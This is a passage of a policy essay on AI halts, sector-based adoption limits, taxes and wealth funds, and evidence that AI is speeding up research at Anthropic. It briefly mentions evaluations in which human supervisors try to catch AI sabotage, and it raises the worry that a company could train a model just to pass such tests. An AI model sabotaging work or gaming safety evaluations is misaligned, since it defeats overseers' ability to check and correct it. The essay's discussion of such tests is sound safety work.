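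An AI halt could follow the same course. People would blame officials if they lifted the halt and a disaster followed, but few would blame them for a cure that researchers never found because the halt stayed in place. Those lost years could do great harm.

The sponsors of the American bill intend the ban on superintelligence to be permanent. Landes (2026) points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing it would take a new act of Congress. The advantage is that no company could talk a regulator into an exception. But if researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, 41 senators could still keep the ban in place.

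The freeze has a weaker exit condition because it depends on hiring staff and writing rules, neither of which shows that AI has become safer. A president could prolong the freeze by leaving jobs unfilled, or end it quickly by filling the department with people who would write undemanding rules. Sanders and Casar give no deadline in their summary. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by contrast, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme, though that is a much smaller job and the department already exists.

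Plan A and MIRI's draft tie the end of the halt to safety, which is the right principle, but neither supplies a test that two governments that distrust each other could apply. A workable condition might require human supervisors to catch nearly all the sabotage in tests like those described earlier, run by independent evaluators. It might also require the same result from several different models, since a company could train one model to pass. Passing would not prove that a superintelligent system was safe, but it could justify raising the limit one step, after which the evaluators would test again at the new level.

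Governments would also have to decide what happens if the tests remain inconclusive. If the halt expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, companies can just wait and lobby against renewal. If it continues until legislators vote to lift it, a minority can keep it going for decades. A fixed expiry date seems better for a freeze by one country, because the disadvantage of stopping alone grows as rivals catch up. Under a treaty that rivals were obeying, that disadvantage would be smaller, and keeping the halt until the tests were passed would be more reasonable.

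## Steer how AI is used and share the gains

Pacing and halts target the companies that develop AI. Some economists focus instead on what happens after a model is in use. They argue that the real limit on fast growth is how quickly workers, firms and public institutions can adapt. They therefore want policy to slow the riskiest uses, direct invention towards things that help people, and spread the income.

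The slowness of government gives this view some support. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, estimates that existing unemployment insurance responds to job losses within six months, but that a new payment programme takes one to three years and retraining or a shorter working week takes three to ten. An economy growing 30% a year would be almost four times as large after five years, so a retraining scheme that took that long could prepare people for jobs that no longer existed.

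### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason for a country to adopt it later. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, for instance by spreading disinformation or helping hackers. If that happens, some sectors will depend on it too much to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's productivity because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

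Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but people become more confident that none is with each year that passes without one. In the main example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%. People learn this as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Sectors should therefore switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

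A sector should switch once its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds

p × a × s × L

where p is the current chance that a disaster is coming, a is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, s is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the total loss if it couldn't. At the start, p is 0.2, a is 0.05 and s is 0.5, so a sector that switches has a 0.5% chance each year of getting stuck in a disaster.

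Faster growth raises L, the discounted loss from a disaster. Suppose a disaster would do damage worth twice a sector's output, and future losses are discounted at 4% a year, as Acemoglu and Lensman do. L is then about 121 times the sector's annual output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 550 times if it improves by 3.8%. The expected loss from each year of use rises from 0.6 to 2.75 times annual output, so the sector should wait longer to adopt the technology. Across the economy, full adoption should take about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Delay also gives up a smaller share of the total benefit in the faster case, because more of that benefit lies in the distant future.

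If a disaster would destroy less than the technology produces, the result reverses, and faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner. The model also works only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, since otherwise the value of the future is infinite. That excludes growth of 30% a year unless people discount the future even more steeply. Much of the jump in L comes from setting the growth rate only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate. The model gives a good reason to be careful with uses that can't be undone, but it doesn't provide a timetable for explosive growth.

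Its treatment of learning is also disputable. Some dangers show up only in use, so waiting will never reveal them. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from waiting and from use. They recommend a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Among the rules they consider, this one gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. They assume that firms can't reverse a step. Where firms can, small trials are safer and the case for a cap is weaker.

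### Limits by sector

Left alone, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media, where AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

A general tax on AI use would slow adoption in every sector, but it wouldn't change which sectors adopt first. The platforms would still adopt before a sector that would bear more of the damage it caused, even if that sector's use of AI were much safer for everyone else. A separate tax for each sector could correct the order, but the government would have to estimate the harm in every sector and keep revising the estimates.

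Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where a disaster would do little harm can use the technology freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this rule is better than leaving firms unregulated if firms in every sector ignore part of the harm. Adding a general tax can improve it further. If firms in the most harmful sectors also bear the most damage themselves, the general tax alone is enough.

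The government still has to sort sectors into two groups, but that takes much less information than setting hundreds of tax rates. The EU's AI Act already does something similar by putting stricter rules on "high-risk" uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related result for research, recommending a fixed tax on risky projects and a hard quota on experiments.

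A limit could also apply to particular decisions within a sector. A power company might use AI to forecast demand but keep people in charge of shutting down parts of the grid. It could also practise running the grid without AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, halving the chance of being unable to stop using AI halves the expected loss, so the company could safely adopt AI sooner.

### Lost wages, weak demand and bad loans

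Chen's paper is mainly about another reason to phase AI in, the risk that a sudden loss of wages causes a recession even while output grows. The paper is a stress test, like those regulators use to check whether a bank would survive a crash, and Chen doesn't offer it as a forecast.

The trouble starts when many firms replace staff with AI at the same time. Each firm saves money, but workers as a group have less to spend. Sales fall, and firms under pressure cut costs by replacing more staff. New kinds of work for people pull in the other direction. Chen derives a growth rate of AI capability above which the spiral wins. Slightly rearranged, it is

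g* = (1 − bc)/(bc) × (m + n/d)

Here b measures how strongly weak sales push firms to automate (0.30 in Chen's estimate), and c is the share of wages that workers spend (0.85). The effect of faster AI progress on jobs is m (0.15), and n is the rate at which new human work appears (0.002). The share of automatable tasks that firms have automated is d (up to 0.80). These values give a threshold of about 45% a year.

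That figure doesn't fit the rest of the paper. In Chen's simulations, labour's share of income collapses without government action when AI capability grows by 20% a year, and Chen calls the run at 40% explosive, yet both rates are below the threshold. The formula also implies that the economy becomes more stable when AI displaces workers more easily, when it should become less stable. The threshold would be a poor trigger for regulation, especially as there is no agreed way to measure annual percentage growth in AI capability.

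The path from wages to credit is more convincing. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for 47–65% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI could take over. If they lost a tenth of their income and cut their spending to match, total consumption would fall by 4.7–6.5%, compared with a fall of 5% in the recession of 2007–09.

Many of these people also have large mortgages. Chen considers a reliable borrower whose income is one and a half times their debt payments and who has about a 2% chance of default each year. A permanent 20% cut in income raises that chance to 18%, and a 30% cut raises it to 40%. American home loans total about $13 trillion, and lenders made them on the assumption that well-paid work is stable. But a general banking crisis would happen only if many borrowers permanently lost income at about the same time and could not refinance.

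Several things could prevent the spiral. AI may make goods cheaper, so that lower wages buy as much as before. Chen also leaves out what the owners of AI do with their profits. In an explosive boom they would presumably spend huge sums on chips, power plants and factories, which would support demand, although it wouldn't replace the wages of people who lost their jobs. Chen ran the model 2,000 times with different assumptions, and in the typical run new work absorbed the displaced workers. About 14% of the runs ended in a severe shortfall of demand, but that share depends on which assumptions Chen chose to vary and isn't an estimate of the real odds.

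The evidence that the spiral has begun is thin. Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But more than half of that gap existed before 2019, and the rest could be due to chance.

Chen would phase AI into finance, healthcare administration and legal services, where rapid job losses could do the most damage to the wider economy, and allow faster use in lower-risk areas. This would hardly help according to the formula, in which halving the share of tasks that firms automate raises the threshold only from 44.6% to 45.3%.

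A better argument for phasing is that it gives governments time to start public payments. Suppose labour's share of income falls by three percentage points a year and a new programme takes two years to set up. The share will have fallen six points before workers receive anything. If the same change takes twice as long, it will have fallen only three. A government that could pay people at once would have much less reason to slow adoption.

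### Steering innovation towards workers

A government could also try to change what inventors make. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, the economist Anton Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with headsets that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. Both technologies raise output, but only the headsets make workers more valuable.

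Korinek would cut taxes on labour, because they make replacing people more attractive. He would perhaps also tax technologies that only replace workers. Public research agencies could ask applicants how their inventions would affect workers. Workers' representatives could have a say in which tools a company buys, since they often know where a tool would help.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, work out when steering is worthwhile. An invention is better for workers if it complements their labour, if the workers it helps are relatively poor, and if labour earns a large share of the income from the goods it affects. Steering is most valuable where the welfare system works badly. If a government could move money to workers at no cost, it could let inventors maximise output and then share out the proceeds itself.

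As AI reduces the value of labour, steering at first becomes more useful. Once labour is worth little, steering becomes less useful because raising workers' productivity brings little gain. The best policy then shifts towards redistribution, and the remaining steering aims directly at human well-being. For example, an invention that relieves loneliness might deserve support even if it created no jobs.

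A robot tax can be temporary for a similar reason. VoxEU, an economics site, describes a model in which the best tax on robots is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. Older workers need protection because they chose their occupations before the robots came, while younger ones can train for something else. That reasoning fails if AI learns the new jobs as fast as people do.

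Steering is also harder with general-purpose AI than with robots. The same model can coach a nurse or replace a clerk, and an assistant that helps with half of a job today may do all of it after the next update. A research agency can fund better headsets, but it has little control over what customers do with a general model. Under explosive growth, steering might be useful for only a few years, so a government would need to have redistribution ready before that period ended.

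### What to tax when wages shrink

Most rich countries depend heavily on taxing work. The economists Korinek and Lockwood have a formula for the most that such taxes can raise, quoted in *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use. As a share of output, the maximum is

w / (1 + εw)

where w is labour's share of income and ε measures how much people cut back their work when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, taxes on labour could raise at most 46% of output when labour earns 60% of income. If labour earned only 10%, the maximum would be under 10% of output. A tax on capital income would become more productive at the same time. At a rate of 20%, it would raise 8% of output if capital earned 40% of income, and 18% if capital earned 90%.

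In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) ask which taxes would still work once AI could do every essential task. They expect income to go mostly to whatever is scarcest. Software can be copied almost instantly, so chips, robots and other physical capital would be scarce instead. A tax on owning such capital, or on the income from it, would therefore still work.

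A token tax, charged on the output of AI models, would at first reduce inequality more than a tax on other capital at the same rate, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated. But Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to earn a shrinking share of income, so the token tax would raise a shrinking share too. This assumes that owners of software can't keep its price high. A company with a monopoly on the best model might keep its price high for years, and the token tax would then remain effective for longer.

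Taxes on particular machines or models also have practical problems. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites sceptics who think a tax on robots or automation would be hard to define and administer, since officials would have to decide, for example, whether a dishwasher was a robot. Tokens are easier to count, but a developer could reduce a token tax by redesigning its model so that each token carried more text.

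According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the International Monetary Fund and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, would rather tax capital or consumption in general. That looks like the better starting point, because a broad tax needs no definition of AI and reaches income from AI wherever in the economy it ends up. But a consumption tax collects little from owners who reinvest nearly everything, as they would in a boom.

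### Funds and payments that keep up

Governments could also own part of the capital. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites work by the economist Giacomo Corneo in which a public wealth fund collects returns on capital and distributes them without the economic damage of very high income taxes. Under universal basic capital, each citizen would hold an equal stake. Growiec and colleagues would not let people sell these stakes, because the poorest would probably sell first and ownership would become concentrated again.

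Paying more out of a fund now makes it harder for the fund to keep up with the economy. Suppose that a country with 340 million people and a yearly output of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States, has a fund worth $3 trillion. The fund's investments earn two percentage points more than the economy's growth rate. The population stays the same, there is no inflation, and nobody adds new money. The fund can either pay out 2% of its value each year and reinvest the rest of its earnings, or pay out everything it earns.

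| Payment per person | Growth 3%, return 5% | Growth 30%, return 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out 2%: first year | $176 | $176 |
| Pay out 2%: after ten years | $237 | $2,433 |
| Pay out 2%: share of output | 0.2% throughout | 0.2% throughout |
| Pay out everything: every year | $441 | $2,824 |
| Pay out everything: share of output | falls from 0.5% to 0.37% | falls from 3.2% to 0.23% |

Faster growth makes people richer in either case. But a fund that stays the same size relative to the economy can pay out only the difference between its return and the growth rate, which explosive growth doesn't necessarily widen. If the return were 40% instead of 32%, the fund could pay out 10% of its value a year, or $882 per person at first. With a two-point difference, paying everyone a tenth of national output would require a fund worth five years' output, which is most of the private wealth in the United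 States today. A government with a fund of realistic size would also need taxes.

Tax-funded payments also have to keep up with growth. In the same country, a basic income of $10,000 a year would be about 11% of output per person. If it stayed fixed, it would fall to 8% after ten years of 3% growth, or to 0.8% after ten years of 30% growth. Even if officials reset the payment every year using the previous year's output, it would always be 23% too small under 30% growth, so they would need to adjust it quarterly or monthly.

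Korinek proposes a "seed" income, which would start small and grow automatically with income from sources other than work. This seems the most practical option to adopt early, because it would cost little if explosive growth never came, and payments could rise without legislators having to agree that an explosion had begun. Growiec and colleagues warn that the owners of capital would lobby for payments that grew more slowly than their profits. At 30% growth, most of the benefit would be lost if payments fell behind for a few years.

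### Faster defences and faster government

A government can also close the gap by helping to build defences faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that time is useful for building defences such as vaccines, safety research and new laws, as well as for learning. Their method still works when a dangerous technology can become safe as defences improve, though harm is harder to contain once the technology is in large-scale use. If defences arrived sooner, the speed limit could rise sooner.

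AI will speed up some parts of defence without government help, so public money is most useful for the parts that will remain slow. In 2020 the US government paid companies to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, so the factories were already running when the trials ended. The first Americans outside the trials got their injections within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. A government could do the same for AI-designed drugs by paying for spare factory capacity and trial sites in advance. In cybersecurity, finding flaws is becoming easy but installing the repairs is slow, so hospitals and water companies need engineers and replacement equipment as much as a better AI model.

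Government offices also differ greatly in how fast they can act. The Treasury sent out the first pandemic relief payments in April 2020, within three weeks of the president signing the law, because it already had the bank details of millions of taxpayers. Chen's estimate of one to three years is too pessimistic for payments like these. But many people who had lost their jobs waited weeks or months for unemployment benefits while old state computer systems were slow to process their claims.

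AI could process such claims, answer questions, and test a proposed rule against thousands of imaginary cases before it took effect. Processing claims faster would also multiply mistakes. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Officials could reasonably let AI approve payments by itself but require a person to review any refusal or accusation. They would also need to keep enough trained staff to take over if the system failed.

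### Lost output and capital flight

Limits on AI adoption reduce output. If AI would raise growth from 3% to 30%, a government that kept it out of the whole economy for a year would leave output about 21% lower at every later date than otherwise. Keeping AI out of only a tenth of the economy for that year would reduce output by about 2%, as long as the other sectors could carry on without the delayed one. Limits on AI in chip design or electricity would reduce output far more because everything else depends on them. Limits in medicine would also lead to some deaths that AI could have prevented.

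These losses are a good argument against broad limits, but a weaker one against limits on a few uses whose harm would be large and permanent. A limit may also stay in place after it is no longer needed, because the people it protects will defend it. Lawyers, for example, benefit from rules that reserve legal work for them. Acemoglu and Lensman's version has an end date, and legislators could require new evidence of danger before extending it.

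The other worry is that taxes would drive capital abroad. Growiec and colleagues accept that capital moves much more easily than workers and that many of these taxes would need international cooperation. More than 130 countries did agree in 2021 to tax large companies' profits at 15% or more, but the United States has since won exemptions for its own companies.

A country acting alone could still collect a good deal of tax. It could tax AI services where customers buy them, as value-added tax does, so that a company couldn't reduce its tax by moving a data centre abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base a company's contributions to a public fund on its domestic sales. The country could also tax land, which can't be moved abroad.

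Some loss of investment might also be worth accepting. If a tax reduced growth from 30% to 28%, output after ten years would be 14% lower than without the tax, but still almost twelve times what it is today. Most people would be better off with a fair share of the smaller total than with almost none of the larger one. The calculation changes if the tax drives away most new investment, which is more likely for a small country with no special advantage than for the United States.

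Countries without large AI companies have a harder time sharing the gains, because the profits from the AI they use may go to owners abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* makes the foreign-owned share of AI's intellectual property one of the main variables in its model. A tax on domestic profits would miss most of the income that goes abroad. These countries would have to rely on taxing sales or on buying shares in foreign AI companies through a public fund while the shares were still affordable.

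## Has the speed-up begun?

The case for each of these policies depends on whether AI has already begun to speed up AI research. If it has, a waiting period or a halt becomes easier to defend, and letting growth run becomes harder. By late 2026 there was good evidence that one company, Anthropic, was improving its models faster than before. People disagreed about how much of the speed-up AI had caused, whether it would keep growing, and why so little of it showed in the economy.

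### What METR saw at Anthropic

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 key employees. According to a summary reprinted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's training efficiency, computing power used for training, spending on AI agents, the amount of code written and internal staff surveys.

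METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

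Training compute grows every year, so it can explain a faster pace of progress only if Anthropic's compute began to grow faster than before. METR saw the figures and is confident that this was not the cause. That counts against Todd's suggestion in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the leap to Mythos might reflect an unusually large rise in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

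METR says its estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate might also be too low, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair worry, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the public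 has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

There are some grounds for that trust. AI companies give METR free access to their models but don't pay it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, as Zvi notes, so it wasn't confirming what it already believed. The best check would be to have a second team study the same evidence without seeing METR's conclusions. A government could arrange that in confidence, without revealing the roadmap to competitors.

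### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", as quoted by Noahpinion. With the 1.9 figure, an 80% share would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had said that human research, not help from AI, produced the gains it could identify in Mythos.

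Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

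Code is easier to count. In July, METR (2026) analyzed what an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the increase would make each of them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive under a standard economic model. This estimate assumes that a line written with AI is worth as much as an older line, and that AI helps only with coding.

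Even then, research doesn't go 2.8 times faster, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for research. Raising L by 2.8 with no extra C makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. The eightfold increase in code therefore shrinks to less than a doubling of progress, close to what METR measured. If each new line were worth only half as much as an old one, the result would be about 1.5.

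Tadepalli's main point is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experimental compute. If AI doubled the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers, the company would have a strong reason to double their experimental compute too, so that they could test all their new ideas. Progress would then double, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%, so AI would account for slightly less than half of the increase.

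This argument concerns what Anthropic had reason to do and doesn't measure what it did. The answer also depends on what counts as AI's contribution. If the company bought more experimental compute only because AI had given it more ideas to test, AI also indirectly caused the progress that came from that compute. The dispute still matters for a regulator, because progress is easier to slow when it needs extra chips.

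Anthropic could settle much of this by showing an auditor how its experimental compute grew before and after October 2025. It could also run a trial in which randomly chosen teams worked without the newest model for a month. The trial would give far better evidence than asking people how productive they feel, though it would slow the company's progress somewhat and wouldn't measure benefits that all teams share, such as better training data.

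### The automation index and the twofold threshold

Anthropic also publishes an estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. A person still chooses the goal and oversees the result, so the figure does not mean that Claude runs a quarter of the company's research programme. The estimate also calls for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

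Such a rise over six months is striking, but the index doesn't measure speed. Suppose the index represents 26% of the researchers' former working time, AI now does this part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

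The index could also rise while people still did the most important work. Writing a thousand routine tests takes more hours than choosing the next training method, but it may contribute much less to the next model. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An index weighted by how much each piece of work improved the final model would be more useful, though much harder to produce. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Todd nevertheless extrapolates from the existing index and expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

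Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a warning threshold if AI capabilities advance, or are about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to progress, and if automation by AI could plausibly explain the increase. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a figure above two plausible.

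METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. According to KSL, METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Anthropic's later estimates were still below two. In September it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company already has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment.

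She is probably right if the policy only requires AI to be a plausible cause of a doubling. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, METR's best guess of about 1.7 is too low, and Tadepalli attributes less than 1.5 to AI. A law that sets a threshold would need to specify which test applies.

### The public record looks steadier

In September the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in an essay published by Noahpinion that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. According to Noahpinion's summary, data from OpenAI show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Research also has diminishing returns, so each improvement in AI should speed up research by less, and continued acceleration would need exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress had accelerated.

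The OpenAI data are good evidence that full automation has not arrived. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But AI can speed up research without doing long tasks alone. If short tasks took up half of a project's time and AI did them instantly, the project would take half as long. Naam's first point is therefore a better argument against an explosion than against a doubling of the pace.

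Public tests supported his last point. Epoch AI's index, which tracks the best public models from all companies, showed no recent speed-up as of August, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress. They also note that Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5 suggested a new, higher trend.

Both results can be right. Anthropic's models could have been improving faster than before while the best model from any company improved at its usual rate. The public index also omits unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Including them makes the record look like a lasting acceleration rather than one jump at Mythos on an otherwise steady path.

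An earlier change in the trend makes the comparison harder. In April, Epoch AI reported that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated. The best-fitting explanation was a switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as older ones. People introduced them, so the change was not a sign of AI improving itself.

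Anthropic's first reasoning model came out in February 2025, in the middle of METR's 20-month comparison period. If the company's models improved at one rate for the first 12 months of that period and twice as fast from then on, METR's method would show a 1.4-fold speed-up after October 2025 without any new acceleration. That could account for almost half of the measured increase. METR dates the change to late 2025, which counts against this explanation, but with only a few models a year, it is hard to tell exactly when the trend changed.

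Independent testing of Anthropic's unreleased models would settle most of this disagreement. If Anthropic has really doubled its pace, those models should score well above the trend of its older models on tests the company didn't choose. The tasks have to be hard enough, because if a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't show how much better it is than the last one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure in public models.

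### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

A doubling of the pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. AI may have given Anthropic a single large boost, after which progress continues at a faster but constant rate. Chan and colleagues judged that the loop was not yet strong enough for an explosion, but thought newer systems were probably getting close.

Anthropic's overall growth can't show which of these is happening, because the company is also adding chips and staff. Testing whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, in the sense used in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, would require subtracting the contribution of the added chips and staff, and the public lacks the internal data to do that.

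The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that the loop is strong enough. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion presents this as a reason to think an explosion is less likely.

Rising costs are limited evidence against an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's estimates already allow for ideas getting harder to find, and the loop can still accelerate as long as r is above 1. Rising costs would be stronger evidence if they continued after AI had replaced most of the paid researchers, since AI labour should get cheaper as the software improves.

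The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite, in a passage Noahpinion also quotes. He thinks AI will get better at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it improved quickly because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person.

The comparison is weakest on research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Unlike a mathematical proof, which is either right or wrong, an experiment can succeed and still lead nowhere. Fist and Khan describe one encouraging result for AI, in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers, over similar periods of five to seven days. A result on one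 problem with a clear score is little evidence about whether AI can choose a research programme, but it makes it harder to claim that only people have research taste.

A shortage of compute could also slow progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In the simpler model, researchers and chips could replace each other, so a huge automated workforce could keep making progress on existing chips. The other model accounted for experiments needing to grow with the largest AI models. In that model, researchers and chips needed each other, so a shortage of chips would hold back even an unlimited workforce.

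The historical data can't distinguish between these models because the companies' staff, chips and largest training runs all grew together. An auditor could distinguish between them using the companies' experiment records. The auditor would take ideas that worked in small tests, see how many also worked in full-size AI models, and check whether the success rate fell as the full-size models grew. A steady fall would mean that researchers need ever more compute.

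METR found no sign at Anthropic that limits on algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to Zvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of these bottlenecks from the public report.

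Waiting for more test scores may not help much in telling a single boost from the early part of an explosion. If Anthropic stays at double its old pace, it will make two years' worth of progress at the old rate over the next year. If the pace doubles again by the end of that year, it will make about 2.9 years' worth. METR's confidence interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so equally noisy data would barely distinguish the two cases. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

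### Why the economy looks normal

Nothing comparable has happened to the economy, where Noah Smith found productivity growth merely decent. One reason is that the AI industry is small relative to the whole economy. Suppose AI companies sold $100 billion worth of services a year in a $30 trillion economy. Tripling those sales in a year would add at most 0.7% to output, and less if customers cut other spending to pay for the services. Another reason is that other businesses benefit later than AI companies do. Fist and Khan note that an AI company's own staff seem to get its best models weeks or even months before customers do. Customers then need time to change how they work.

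Total output can also suggest a speed-up that has not begun. Building a data centre raises measured output during construction, even if the AI inside never makes anyone more productive. Chan and colleagues write that frontier companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. An investment boom like this shows only that companies expect a speed-up.

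Counts of firms that use AI are not much better. A bank that lets staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated half of its back office. The count can therefore rise quickly while output per worker hardly changes, or level off while firms that already use AI automate much more of their work. A more informative survey would measure the share of a firm's work that AI does without someone redoing it.

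The most useful economic evidence would come from industries where AI can do much of the work and little has to be physically built, such as software and customer support. If AI is as useful as the tests suggest, output per hour should start to grow faster there than in similar industries. Statisticians would have to count products that customers buy and problems that support staff solve, rather than lines of code and messages, which AI makes almost free to produce. If test scores kept rising at twice the old rate for several years and no such difference in growth appeared, the tests would probably be measuring skills that matter less outside AI companies than inside them.

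## Acting before the growth shows in the figures

A government that waited several years for output per hour to rise would have good evidence, but might have little left to decide by then. Most legislators would not accept that a speed-up was happening until the public had heard about it from an AI company, firms had bought AI, and statisticians had measured those firms' output. AI would keep improving during each of these steps.

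### How long the news takes

The first delay is the weeks or months in which a company uses a new model only internally. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) think this delay could grow, because a company whose best model speeds up its own research has a reason to keep that model to itself. They warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret. Their report came out of a workshop at Georgetown University with researchers from AI companies, government and academia.

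Adoption usually takes much longer. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. Six years later the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth didn't pick up until about 1995. Firms may adopt AI faster because they can use it on computers they already own. But four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, productivity growth was still unremarkable.

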